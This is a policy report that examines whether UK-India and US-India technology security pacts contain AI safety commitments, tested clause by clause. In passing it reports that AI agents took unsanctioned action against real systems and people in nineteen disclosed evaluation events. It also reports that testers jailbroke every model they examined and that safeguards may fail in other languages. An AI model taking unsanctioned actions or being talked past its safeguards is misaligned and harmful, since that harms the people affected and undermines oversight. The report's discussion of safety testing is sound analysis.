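# Do security-led technology pacts between middle powers carry AI safety commitments?

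## What these pacts are and what would count as an AI safety commitment

A security-led technology pact is an agreement between governments to work together on technologies such as semiconductors, telecommunications and artificial intelligence, with national security advisers, defence ministries or economic-security officials in charge. India and the United States launched the Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET) in January 2023, and India and the United Kingdom launched the Technology Security Initiative (TSI) in July 2024. Other examples are the technology programme of the Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States) and Pillar II of AUKUS, the advanced-technology half of a defence partnership between Australia, the UK and the United States. The more recent Pax Silica is a US-led initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to models.

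Over the same years, governments began to treat AI safety as work for the state. Several set up institutes to test the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier AI, for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour. A pact on AI could oblige its parties to do some of this testing together or to share their findings. It could also just endorse "responsible" AI in a single sentence. Telling these two kinds of pact apart requires definitions, and several of the terms are disputed.

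### Why security officials run technology cooperation

Governments have long tried to keep useful technology away from rivals. During the Cold War, the United States and its partners did so through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). CoCom did not stop every prohibited sale. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), an article on what CoCom can teach about controls on China, reports that a Japanese and a Norwegian firm sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machinery in breach of the rules. The first Trump administration returned to the method with restrictions on Chinese firms, notably Huawei, and the Biden administration greatly expanded it.

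The policy combines denying technology to a rival with investment. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser (the official who coordinates security policy for a head of government), argued in The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) that to compete with China, the United States had to invest in its own strength at home and with its allies, above all in frontier technology. Rasser (2023) told a US congressional commission that technology was a "key enabler of economic, political, and military power" and that leaders in Washington and Beijing agreed on this. Once governments think of technology this way, they see cooperation on it as part of managing alliances, and the officials who handle alliances take it up.

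There is also an administrative reason, since a single semiconductor project can need an export licence from one ministry, research money from another and a defence clearance from a third. *The India-United Kingdom Technology and Security Initiative* (Chaudhuri, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2025) argues that oversight by the national security advisers can reduce this friction between departments. It also reports that the UK adopted the design after India's adviser stopped in London on the way home from launching iCET in Washington, and the UK side told the Indian team it liked the structure. The advantage lasts only as long as the coordinating office has authority. Just Security's *Missing Convener* cites a *Financial Times* judgement of August 2025 that the process led by the US National Security Council had "largely broken down".

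Officials usually produce a political statement or fact sheet, a list of fields, and a timetable of reviews, and seldom a treaty. In the pact described by the UK government's *UK-India Technology Security Initiative factsheet* (2024), which the two prime ministers launched, the national security advisers choose priorities, their deputies review progress every six months, and ordinary ministries do the work in each field. iCET, the US-India initiative, has a similar structure. When it began, journalists in both countries kept asking what the deal was. Chaudhuri (2023) answered in *What is the United States-India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET)?* that iCET was a framework with eight to ten streams of cooperation and not a deal, at least not one like the two countries' 2008 nuclear agreement. The two security councils could convene the ministries, companies and universities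 involved but did not own the results.

Such a framework is easy to start and to neglect. The White House's *United States and India Elevate Strategic Partnership* (2023), the founding fact sheet of iCET, promised a further meeting in New Delhi later that year, but the advisers did not hold it until June 2024, according to the White House's *The United States and India Continue to Chart an Ambitious Course* (2024). Parliaments do not ratify such statements and courts cannot enforce them, so the force of any promise depends on its wording and on the parties' willingness to be seen keeping it.

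### Who counts as a middle power

Canadian officials put the term "middle power" forward in the 1940s, during the negotiations that created the United Nations, because Canada and Australia wanted a recognised place between the great powers and everyone else. Robertson and Carr (2023), in *Is anyone a middle power?*, find that scholars have since defined middle powers in four ways: by the role a state plays in international bodies, by its rank in size and strength, by how it behaves, and by whether it claims the title. Ranking does not match how the label is used, although it sounds like the most objective method. Canada and Australia generally come between eighth and fifteenth in the world, far from the middle of 195 states, and countries ranked close to them, such as Brazil and Iran, almost never get the label. Robertson and Carr want scholars to stop using it. Higgott (2026), who helped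 develop the behavioural definition, concedes that there is still no definitive one but sees a recognisable group, whose members now hedge between the United States and China issue by issue.

Writers on AI use "middle power" more narrowly. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or rules affect how others deploy frontier models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) likewise contrasts Europe, Japan and South Korea with the two countries that dominate the technology.

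The UK and India are hard to classify as middle powers. Oxford Political Review's *Beyond the Carney Moment* (2026) reports a World Economic Forum definition that makes the UK a great power because it holds a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. The narrower AI usage may also exclude the UK, since Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, counts it among the jurisdictions with frontier AI companies. India's government would rather not be called a middle power. The Diplomat's *The Emerging Exception* (2025) describes India as a country that regards itself as an emerging great power. Higgott puts India among the "swing states", and Fernández Aparicio and Pandey (2026), in *The Concept of Middle Powers and Their Strategies*, treat it as a middle power alongside Spain, Canada, Brazil and Türkiye.

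For comparing pacts, a middle power can be loosely defined as a state with real influence that is not a superpower. The UK, Japan, Australia, Canada and South Korea qualify, and India does with reservations. The United States is not a middle power by any definition, and it is a party to iCET, the Quad and AUKUS and leads Pax Silica. Of the pacts named so far, only the TSI is between middle powers alone. If the others contain little on AI safety, Washington's preferences could explain this as easily as anything about middle powers or security officials.

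### Institutes, evaluations and what governments can share

The UK and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023, and Japan established its own in February 2024. According to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), all three were technical bodies inside government, with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI and no power to regulate. The UK had set aside about £100 million for its institute up to 2030, and the United States $10 million for 2024–25. iCET began ten months before the first institutes were announced, so its founders could not have assigned work to one.

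Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in their twenty jurisdictions still has no authority to act on what it discovers. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that the British institute already had unrivalled access to models before release and that nothing suggested its design needed reform (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). That access depends on developers' cooperation, so if a government promises an ally a look at an unreleased model, the company can still refuse.

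The institutes' main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. To test ability, evaluators set tasks in areas such as hacking, chemistry or biology and use various techniques to get the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. To test safeguards, they try to get the model to bypass its restrictions, or "jailbreak" it. Chi Onwurah, a member of Parliament, reminded Narayan that the institute's testers had jailbroken every system in its December 2025 report. Tests can also reveal behaviour that nobody asked for. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 the UK institute disclosed nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people.

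Evaluation sharing covers several activities that differ widely in sensitivity. Two governments can exchange methods or results, give each other access to models, or run a test together. Thurnherr sorts these by whether the information is a company's property and whether a leak would help someone build a more capable model or misuse an existing one. Standards for evaluations, definitions of an AI incident and testing software such as the UK institute's Inspect platform raise little concern on either count. Detailed methods are harder to judge, because a good method for eliciting a dangerous ability works just as well for an attacker. Results obtained before a model's release, access to the unreleased model and the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) are the most sensitive. Thurnherr would not by default share these with the institutes' international network, but allows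 that the UK and the United States might share them bilaterally with particular trusted allies.

Joint testing has a precedent. In April 2024 the US and UK AI safety institutes pledged to hold joint red-team exercises, in which testers play the attacker, and to share evaluation datasets (ITU, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, 2025).

Thurnherr's scheme offers a reason to use the security channel, though Thurnherr does not make this argument. If the most valuable findings can be shared only between governments that trust each other with secrets, then a pact between their security advisers is a sensible place to arrange the exchange. This does not show whether anyone has used such a pact for that purpose.

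### Three meanings of "security"

The word "security" is confusing in this field because it has three uses. It can mean that security officials run the cooperation, whatever its subject. It can also mean protecting AI systems against theft, tampering and attack, which the National Cyber Security Centre, among others, handles in Britain. Since February 2025, the British government has also used "security" for much of the work it previously called AI safety.

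Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It would gain a criminal misuse team working with the Home Office and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Kyle said, however, that its work "won't change". Ten days later, in a statement to Parliament titled *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) added that the new name better fitted what the team had always done, and that the institute would share its research with allies.

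The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) took a more sceptical view, reading the defence partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards military and security use of frontier AI. A year later, Narayan gave the Joint Committee on Human Rights an account slightly at odds with Kyle's. The minister, who acknowledged that the account was second-hand, said the institute was increasingly concentrating on national security and that its new name may have helped it recruit people from that field.

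The evidence favours Kyle on the narrower question of whether the institute dropped the risk that a model itself misbehaves. The February statement mentioned risks arising "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and the nineteen events of July 2026 are findings of that kind. So "AI security" in a pact may well mean testing models. It may equally mean protecting chips and networks from intruders, which obliges nobody to find out how a model behaves. Readers can tell which is meant only from the activity the pact describes.

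### Five tests for a commitment

An AI safety commitment is a stated undertaking to test AI systems, share evaluations, report incidents or limit risks. Many statements in diplomatic texts come close to this but fall short. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), which researchers at the University of Toronto use to check whether governments keep their summit promises, defines a commitment as a public, collective statement of intent that is discrete, precise, politically binding and directed at the future. Statements that use "agree" or "pledge" count, those that use "support" or "promote" sometimes count, and those that use "welcome" or "urge" do not. A goal as broad as "peace" or "prosperity" counts only if the leaders attach a specific measure to it.

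Five questions adapt this to AI safety and add a check on delivery. Two invented sentences show how they work.

| Test | "We support trustworthy AI." | "The two institutes will jointly test a model by June and publish the method." |
|---|---|---|
| Does the text name a risk? | No | No |
| Does it promise an action? | No | Yes, a joint test and a publication |
| Does it assign a body? | No | Yes, the two institutes |
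| Does it set money or a date? | No | Yes, June |
| Is there a public record of delivery? | Nothing to deliver | Unknown until June |

The first sentence fails every test. Its verb is one of the doubtful ones, and "trustworthy AI" is as broad a goal as "prosperity", so no later event could show that the parties had broken their word. The second is plainly a commitment, but it doesn't say what the institutes must test for, so they could satisfy it by checking translation quality. Adding "for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon" would fix this, but it would also make the promise to publish harder to keep, for the reason Thurnherr gives about detailed methods. A careful drafter might offer a summary of the method instead.

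The question about the promised action matters most because it decides whether a commitment exists at all. The risk, the body and the money or date show how firm the commitment is, and the record shows whether the parties acted on it. Documents of this kind can meet this standard. In the founding fact sheet of iCET, the two governments promised that NASA and the Indian Space Research Organisation would bring together American and Indian space companies within a year. That promise has an action, two responsible bodies and a deadline, and it came out of a meeting led by national security advisers.

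The method is seriously limited because it covers only what governments publish. A pact may have a classified annex, and officials may exchange test results in private. Chaudhuri, writing a month after iCET's launch, found only four substantive official references to it in public. The material Thurnherr would reserve for trusted allies is also what those allies have most reason to keep secret. This biases any comparison against the security channel, because a civilian institute gets credit for the agreements it publishes, while a defence ministry that shares the same findings in secret does not. A missing commitment is good evidence that the parties chose not to bind themselves in public, but much weaker evidence that they don't cooperate at all.

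## The UK–India Technology Security Initiative

The TSI is a good pact to examine first because the United States is not a party to it and did not have to agree to its wording. The two governments launched it on 24 July 2024, when David Lammy, foreign secretary in a Labour government less than three weeks old, was visiting New Delhi. British and Indian officials had begun work on it under the Conservatives. Chaudhuri and colleagues report that officials had done a fair amount of work on the TSI before its formal launch, unlike iCET, the US–India initiative it was modelled on.

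The initiative's founding text, a UK government factsheet, covers telecoms, critical minerals, semiconductors, AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and health technology, and advanced materials. The two countries' national security advisers and their deputies oversee all seven fields, and the chapter on each field ends by naming the ministries responsible. The governments also promised a dialogue on global technology governance, to coordinate their positions on technical standards, and a separate mechanism for licensing and regulatory problems that hold up trade. The deputies held their first meeting in London at the end of January 2025, six months after the launch, so their half-yearly reviews started roughly on schedule.

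Despite its name and its coordinators, the TSI has little to do with defence. A week after the launch, Nachiappan and Tanwar's *Exploring New Frontiers* compared it with iCET, its American counterpart, and found no commitment to produce drones, artillery or missiles together. They found more on technical standards and the rules of the internet. They thought China was the unstated reason for both pacts, and that the British and Indian governments wanted to depend less on Chinese technology and to limit the growth of China's technology industry. The TSI was still a likely place for AI safety commitments, because it dealt with civilian subjects and standards, and Britain had just founded the world's first AI safety institute.

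### The AI chapter, clause by clause

The chapter opens with a promise that the two countries "will work towards safe, responsible, human-centric and trustworthy AI" that promotes global good and makes their governance frameworks more compatible. This promise closely resembles the invented sentence about trustworthy AI that failed all five tests. "Work towards" commits them to effort, and the text defines none of the four adjectives.

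In the first of the eight undertakings that follow, the governments agree to cooperate more closely in the G20, the United Nations and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental forum that India chaired in 2024. The same clause contains the chapter's only use of the word "safety", where both sides "welcome the outcomes" of the UK's AI Safety Summit and of India's GPAI summit. The British summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, was mainly about the dangers of frontier AI, and India signed its declaration. The governments could have built on that declaration in the factsheet, for instance by naming which of its aims they would pursue together. They only welcomed the outcomes, and the University of Toronto's coding manual does not count "welcome" as a commitment.

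Most of the other undertakings are about using and selling AI. The governments promise a mechanism for exchanging policy on applications, trade missions, support for research partnerships such as an existing one on weather and climate, and shared knowledge about machine-learning models and data governance. They also promise to encourage links between the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and Indian institutions, and to commission a group of experts to report on where the two countries should collaborate.

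The clause on bias is more specific. A model is biased if, for example, it rejects loan applications from one group more often than equally sound applications from another. The governments promise to equip researchers, officials and companies to detect and reduce such bias through joint bias-detection challenges, a platform for developing and testing remedies, and a jointly hosted conference. The challenges are a form of evaluation, since entrants examine how a system behaves and report what they find. The clause therefore meets the definition of an AI safety commitment, although it covers only one risk and is as much about training people as testing particular models.

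Another clause concerns a possible joint Centre for Responsible AI, which would be staffed by British and Indian experts from universities and industry. The governments promised to build on work by IIT Madras, the Indian Institute of Science and the universities of Southampton and Oxford, whose recommendations would provide "building blocks" for such a centre, but they did not promise to create it. The factsheet does not specify whether the centre would test anything.

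The governments gave the whole chapter to two civilian ministries, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in London and the Ministry of Electronics and IT in New Delhi, which were to work through their existing dialogue. The British department also housed the AI Safety Institute, so its officials could have involved the institute without any mention in the text. But the chapter does not mention a safety institute, frontier models, sharing evaluations or reporting incidents.

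The simplest explanation may be that India had no AI safety institute in July 2024. Pacts between equals tend to pair similar bodies, and the British institute had no Indian counterpart. This explains the absence of institutes from the pact better than the absence of risks, because the ministries could have agreed to exchange incident reports or test results without an institute on each side.

The omission of misuse from the biotechnology chapter is more surprising, because help with biological weapons is one of the main dangers the British institute tests models for. In the chapter, the governments agree to exchange insights on AI tools for work that includes genomics and gene therapy, and to launch a partnership on engineering biology. The chapter does mention responsible innovation and each country's ethical and legal requirements.

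Other parts of the factsheet are much more specific than the AI chapter. In telecoms, the governments paired SONIC Labs, a British test facility run by the Digital Catapult and the regulator Ofcom, with India's Centre for Development of Telematics, and asked them to collaborate on approaches to testing. They also promised a joint research programme in 2024 and named its funders. In critical minerals, they named three universities to lead an observatory of supply chains. The same advisers were able to assign testing to named laboratories and set a date for mobile networks, where both countries had laboratories ready, but they did not do this for AI models. Security-led pacts can therefore make precise promises, so the absence of AI safety from the text must have another explanation.

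### What the governments delivered in the first two years

The two countries held the first AI event, a conference in Bengaluru, in February 2025. According to the British government's first-anniversary statement, as reported in The Tribune's *India, UK mark one year of Tech Security Initiative* (2025), it was the first UK–India conference on AI, and it advanced responsible AI development. The factsheet had included a promise to hold a conference on AI bias. The Bengaluru conference may have covered bias as part of a broader programme, but the public accounts do not establish that it fulfilled the promise.

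In the same month, Peter Kyle renamed the British institute and announced that it would not work on bias. Bias is the only AI risk that the TSI names, and the British body with the most experience of testing models was no longer an obvious candidate to work on it. Other British organisations, including the Alan Turing Institute, could still do so.

The anniversary statement of July 2025 reported more concrete progress in telecoms and minerals than in AI. The governments had funded a £7 million research programme on future telecoms, and the minerals observatory had finished its first phase and had £1.8 million for a second. On AI, apart from the conference, they announced a plan for a joint centre "to promote trusted AI innovations". Two months later a British trade minister, Chris Bryant, answered a parliamentary question about the pact's progress, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Technology*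 (2025). The only project he cited was the telecoms programme. He didn't mention safety, but this means little because the question was about investment.

In Mumbai on 9 October 2025, the prime ministers, Keir Starmer and Narendra Modi, announced the India–UK Joint Centre for AI. The UK government's *India-UK Joint Statement* (2025) describes the centre as "advancing responsible and trustworthy AI" in health, climate, financial technology and engineering biology. The word "responsible", previously in the centre's name, now appears in its description instead. More importantly, the statement defines the centre by the industries it will serve. It does not say whether the centre will examine models for dangerous abilities, check their safeguards or publish evaluations, even though engineering biology directly raises those questions.

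The same paragraph announced the India–UK Connectivity and Innovation Centre for telecoms, with at least £24 million of joint funding in its first phase. The next day, the UK government's *India-UK Connectivity and Innovation Centre* (2025) added that the money would cover four years and that BT, Ericsson and Nokia planned to contribute directly to the research. UK Research and Innovation, the British public research funder, named the bodies behind the centre in *New initiatives launched during Prime Minister visit to India*: two of its own parts, working with the UK technology department and India's Department of Telecommunications. The prime ministers gave no comparable details for the AI centre, only its name and four fields.

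The AI centre has no published budget, though the partners may be paying for it from existing programmes. Testing advanced models takes specialist staff and computing power, and nobody outside government can judge whether the centre has either. Some of the telecoms money will also pay for AI research, since one of the telecoms centre's three research areas is the use of AI in networks and another is telecoms cybersecurity. This research could make networks safer, but neither government would learn from it how a general-purpose model behaves when it has access to a bank's systems or a biology laboratory.

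### The Westminster Hall debate

On 28 April 2026 members of Parliament debated the TSI in Westminster Hall, a second chamber of the House of Commons where members may not call votes on the subject (Parallel Parliament, *UK-India Technology Security Initiative Debate*). Dan Aldridge, a Labour member just back from India with the Business and Trade Committee, opened the debate. The full exchange, published in Westminster Brief's *UK-India Technology Security Initiative* (2026), contains one reference to testing AI for safety, which Aldridge made. Aldridge praised the pact for emphasising governance as well as innovation, and said it was vital to have a trusted democratic partner with whom Britain could develop shared frameworks, do joint research and "exchange expertise on safety and bias testing".

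That remark does not prove that the TSI includes safety testing. Aldridge is a backbencher, not a minister, and was explaining why the partnership is valuable. Aldridge did not mention any test that the two countries had run or planned. The speech was also unreliable on the pact's AI work, since Aldridge said the joint AI centre was meant to advance AI in telecoms and telecoms cybersecurity, which is the connectivity centre's job.

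Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied for the government but did not address the point about testing. Narayan said the Joint Centre for AI had already delivered "several joint AI innovation projects" in priority areas such as healthcare, climate, energy, agriculture and finance. This list added energy and agriculture to the one the prime ministers gave in October, and left out engineering biology. The minister named none of the projects and gave no figure for the centre's funding, but repeated the £24 million for telecoms. Narayan said the centre would also enable "the safe adoption of AI" in the pact's other sectors. Much of the rest of the speech was about jobs, Indian investment in Britain and trade.

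Narayan said that the British national security adviser had led talks on the TSI in Delhi the previous week, and that the two sides had agreed its next phase "must prioritise business engagement and growth". Since the advisers set the pact's priorities, this is the best public evidence of where they want to take it. In this case the security officials chose to prioritise commerce, and did not push a military agenda or redefine safety as national security. They may have been following their political leaders, who had signed a trade agreement the year before, and a civilian ministry might have made the same choice.

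Business engagement is compatible with safety work. A bank buying an AI product needs to know that it works, and a seller may welcome a recognised test. But commercial demand supports some kinds of testing better than others. A customer will pay to find out whether a system gives its clients wrong answers, while it has much less reason to pay for a study of whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

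### Pilots and a third priority

Narayan returned to India in December 2026. The Cabinet Office's *British AI innovators team up with leading Indian tech firms* (2026), the announcement for the five-day visit, introduced four winners of the UK–India AI Adoption Accelerator, which matches British companies that have market-ready AI products with Indian companies willing to try them. Three of the pilots are ordinary business projects. Exception, an Edinburgh company, will test AI agents for regulated industries with Infosys. Two other companies will work with HCL, one on tracing revenue that was earned but not collected and the other on connecting internal systems to several AI models.

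In the fourth, the British company Disseqt AI will work with CRED, an Indian financial technology company, on new ways of "stress-testing, monitoring and governing AI agents". An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, often with access to other software. To stress-test one, engineers typically give it unusual or hostile inputs and see whether it exceeds its permissions, leaks data or takes a harmful shortcut. Monitoring checks for the same behaviour once the agent is in use. The nineteen events the British institute disclosed in July 2026 were failures of this general kind.

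This pilot is the closest thing to AI safety testing in the public record of UK–India technology cooperation, but it falls well short of evaluation sharing between governments. Two companies will do the work, on agents in one industry. The Cabinet Office did not announce that either government would receive the results, that the companies would publish a method or that a safety institute would take part. It described the accelerator as strengthening a partnership centred on the TSI, so it is unclear whether the accelerator is formally part of the pact. If the companies publish a good method, others could use it.

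In the same announcement, Narayan said both countries recognised that AI must be "put to work safely, responsibly". Like "safe adoption" in April, this refers to how organisations introduce AI. The concern is legitimate, since a hospital or bank that introduces AI badly can do real harm. But a government can commit to safe adoption without testing what frontier models can do or whether they evade control.

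Narayan went further on 3 December, in an interview at the Global Technology Summit in Delhi published in Webindia123's *UK, India focusing on semiconductor, AI security partnerships* (2026). The minister listed semiconductors, the adoption of AI in particular sectors and, "thirdly", the future of AI security. Narayan said Britain had led on AI security and India had deep interests in it, adding, "I think we can do a lot more together". The minister also said that Britain wanted to bring G20 countries together on technical standards to enforce AI guardrails, and that the UK and India could lead in shaping them.

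It is unclear what Narayan meant by "AI security". Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan* (2026) summarised the three priorities as semiconductor research, responsible AI adoption and cybersecurity, then reported that the two countries could help shape global standards for AI safety. The interview suggests a meaning broader than cybersecurity. Narayan discussed cyber risks separately, in connection with encryption that can withstand quantum computers, and the claim that Britain has led the way makes most sense as a reference to the AI Security Institute. If so, a British minister was proposing to extend the partnership to the institute's kind of work. He named no test, institution or date, and "a lot more" suggests that the two countries have not done much so far.

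### India's AI Safety Institute

To test models jointly with India, Britain would need an Indian partner. Two months after the TSI's launch, when the idea of an Indian AI safety institute was still at an early stage, Chaudhuri (2024) offered "loose thoughts" in *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* on what one might look like, and warned that India rarely does things the way others think it should. That December, Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Safety Institute* argued that India could run the first such institute in the Global South and act as a bridge between developed and developing countries. It added that India already had an international basis for cooperation, having joined 26 other countries and the European Union in the 2024 Seoul ministerial statement, which reaffirmed a collaborative approach to AI safety.

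Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's IT minister, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025. It belongs to the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme. A small hub coordinates universities and other partners, which research subjects such as reducing bias, detecting deepfakes and auditing algorithms. The British institute, by contrast, has its own technical staff to test models. If the two agreed to run joint evaluations, the Indian institute would have to find people and computing power among its partners.

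The debate in India in autumn 2026 suggests that many there do not yet regard the institute as a working test body. In September, Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) reported that incidents involving AI agents had revived the argument over whether India needs independent testing and binding oversight of frontier systems. In October, some twenty months after Vaishnaw's announcement, the Hindustan Times published an opinion article titled *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026). One commentator's headline cannot establish what the institute does day to day, but it would be surprising if India had a well-known laboratory for testing frontier models.

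In Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026), Sudeep Shrivastava, the chief operating officer of the IndiaAI Mission, called for wider consultation on AI safety rules. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, pointed to a lack of Indian benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to measure and compare models. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in Hindi or Tamil, and developers will miss the difference without tests in those languages.

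That gap would suit joint work because the two institutes could build tests in Indian languages without exchanging secrets or needing access to unreleased models. Britain would benefit too, since people anywhere can use these languages to get around a model's safeguards.

There is no sign that the institutes have done this or anything similar. The factsheet, the anniversary statement, the prime ministers' joint statement and Narayan's accounts of April and December 2026 mention no joint test, staff exchange or agreement between them. India's lack of an institute can explain the omission from the July 2024 text, but not from the joint statement of October 2025, when both countries had one. Officials or researchers may have been in contact privately, but Britain was willing to put such cooperation with Canada in writing. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026),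 published seven weeks before Narayan's December visit to India, recommits the British and Canadian institutes to working together and mentions coordinated evaluations.

### What think tanks and industry asked for

Governments often fill in the details of a broad framework with measures that outside experts and companies press for. Two sets of detailed proposals for the TSI appeared in 2025, and neither included joint testing of frontier models.

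Chaudhuri and colleagues, at the think tank Carnegie India, based their assessment of the pact on a closed meeting in London of sixty officials, scientists, investors and others, and on further conversations in both capitals. They complained that the pact lacked a clear strategic purpose. Administrators seemed to be driving it, they wrote, and without political backing it might become just another means of scientific cooperation. They wanted a few ambitious joint projects, such as gene editing inside the body and semiconductors made from ultra-thin materials. Their six recommendations were a dialogue on strategic trade, workshops on export controls, centres in India modelled on Britain's "Catapults" (which help companies turn research into products), joint funding, a scheme for start-ups, and closer links with India's national technology missions.

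The article discusses AI mainly in terms of chips, data centres and ways to make money. Its recommendation on national missions could have led to safety work, because the IndiaAI Mission includes the safety institute, but the article does not make that connection. It was written by people who had studied iCET closely and were looking for ways to make the TSI more strategic. Evidently neither they nor the people they consulted saw AI safety as a way to do that. Eleven months later, the national security advisers chose business and growth as the priority for the next phase.

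techUK's *Securing the Future* (2025), which the British technology trade association wrote with the Confederation of Indian Industry, comes closer. Its five main recommendations are about research funding, visas, export licences, a technology centre in India and regular talks between industry and the two governments. Its section on AI, however, identifies a practical safety problem. Companies that sell AI in both countries do not know how to prove that their systems are reliable, safe and lawful, because neither government recognises the other's methods of AI assurance, the checks and documents that provide such proof. techUK wanted the future Centre for Responsible AI to develop compatible approaches, with help from an existing working group on responsible and trustworthy AI.

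Mutual recognition would matter because the two governments would have to agree on what counts as an adequate test. But techUK suggested that they concentrate on "demonstrated and systemic" harms and match precautions to each use of AI. Much of a safety institute's work is looking for dangerous abilities before they hurt anyone, and a rule that favours demonstrated harms would give that work a low priority. Industry uses "safety" to mean that a product can be trusted in its intended use, roughly as Narayan did in April.

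The paper also offers some evidence of whether the governments delivered what they promised. techUK reminded them that they had promised a platform for developing and testing remedies for bias, and said it would welcome seeing this put into practice. So a year after the launch, the trade association most closely involved in the pact did not think the platform existed. It proposed that the two sides agree on performance indicators each year and review them every quarter, which would have made such failures easier to spot.

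### The five tests applied

The bias clause, the Joint Centre for AI and the pilot on AI agents are the three parts of the record specific enough to be worth testing.

| Test | Bias clause (July 2024) | Joint Centre for AI (October 2025) | Disseqt–CRED pilot (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the text name a risk? | Yes, bias | No | Only by implication |
| Does it promise an action? | Yes: challenges, a platform and a conference | Research and innovation, but no testing | Yes, trials of stress-testing and monitoring |
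| Does it assign a body? | Two ministries, for the whole AI chapter | Yes, the centre | Two companies |
| Does it set money or a date? | No | No | No |
| Is there a public record of delivery? | A general AI conference; none for the challenges or platform | A minister's mention of unnamed projects | Too early |

Of the three clauses, only the bias clause commits the two governments themselves to act on a stated risk of AI. The TSI therefore contains an AI safety commitment, but a weak one. The governments set no deadline, and the conference is the only one of the three promised activities with even a possible match.

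The pact makes no commitment on frontier AI that could be assessed. Narayan's third priority could become one if the governments set a specific task and assigned someone to carry it out, for example by asking the two institutes to publish a set of safety tests in Indian languages by a certain date. The deputy national security advisers could arrange this at one of their regular reviews, without negotiating a new agreement.

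## The United States and India: from iCET to the AI Opportunity Partnership

iCET, the model for the TSI, has left a longer paper trail on AI than the TSI has. Between January 2023 and February 2026, the American and Indian governments issued at least seven joint texts that deal with AI. In the first they proposed common benchmarks for trustworthy AI, and in the last they wrote that they wanted to move beyond a "paralysis of fear". Narendra Modi was India's prime minister throughout, while the American presidency passed from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The series therefore gives some idea of how much depends on politics in Washington, and how much on the security officials who ran most of the cooperation.

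### Benchmarks in 2023, research grants in 2024

The White House published a fact sheet in January 2023, after the first iCET meeting. AI standards are the third item in its list on strengthening "innovation ecosystems". The two governments proposed to draw on global efforts "to develop common standards and benchmarks for trustworthy AI". They would coordinate on standards that companies, researchers and governments could all accept, and would keep the results in line with democratic values.

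If two countries use the same benchmarks, they can compare results for the same model and notice when one has missed something. No government had an AI safety institute yet, but officials could have built on the clause to share evaluations.

The promise was still loose, because the governments did not define "trustworthy" or name an agency to do the work. They also did not make clear whether AI standards were among the initiatives they were "launching" or the cooperation they were "welcoming". Two suitable bodies, the US Commerce Department and India's IT ministry, did send senior officials to the meeting.

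Biden and Modi were more explicit about danger that June. In the White House's *Joint Statement from the United States and India* (2023), they acknowledged "profound opportunities and significant risks associated with AI" and committed to develop collaboration on trustworthy and responsible AI, including generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content). They also promised to reduce discrimination and bias. The University of Toronto's coding manual treats "committed" as a strong verb, and bias is a specific risk. But the leaders promised only "collaboration" and didn't indicate who would do what. The statement's new money for AI was a $2 million grant programme for joint development and commercialisation of AI and quantum technology.

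By the time the national security advisers met again in June 2024, the United States had an AI safety institute and India had signed the Bletchley declaration. The advisers could have handed the benchmarks to an expert body, but the White House fact sheet on the meeting omits the standards item. AI shares a heading with quantum technology and high-performance computing, and the only item under that heading specifically about AI is a research competition called "Quantum Technologies and AI for Transforming Lives". Elsewhere, the governments reported research grants that included machine learning, and an AI product from the American company General Atomics and the Indian start-up 114ai to help military commanders follow events across several domains of warfare.

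The same fact sheet includes firm arrangements for testing other technologies. The US aid agency gave Qualcomm and Mavenir $5 million to test mobile network technology in India with Bharti Airtel, and Qualcomm added $9.4 million. A new consortium called INDUSWERX was to give companies access to facilities that test and certify defence products. Like the TSI, which British and Indian officials wrote a month later, the fact sheet is much more precise about testing telecoms equipment than about testing AI models.

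### What iCET delivered on AI

The leaders themselves seem to have thought AI was lagging. In September 2024, Biden and Modi praised iCET for its success in space, semiconductors and telecoms, according to *United States and India Continue to Expand Comprehensive and Global Strategic Partnership* on the Indian prime minister's website, PMINDIA. They promised more regular meetings to "improve the momentum" in other fields, listing AI first. They also welcomed seventeen new research awards for AI and quantum technology, and an agreement for IBM to run its AI platform on an Indian supercomputer.

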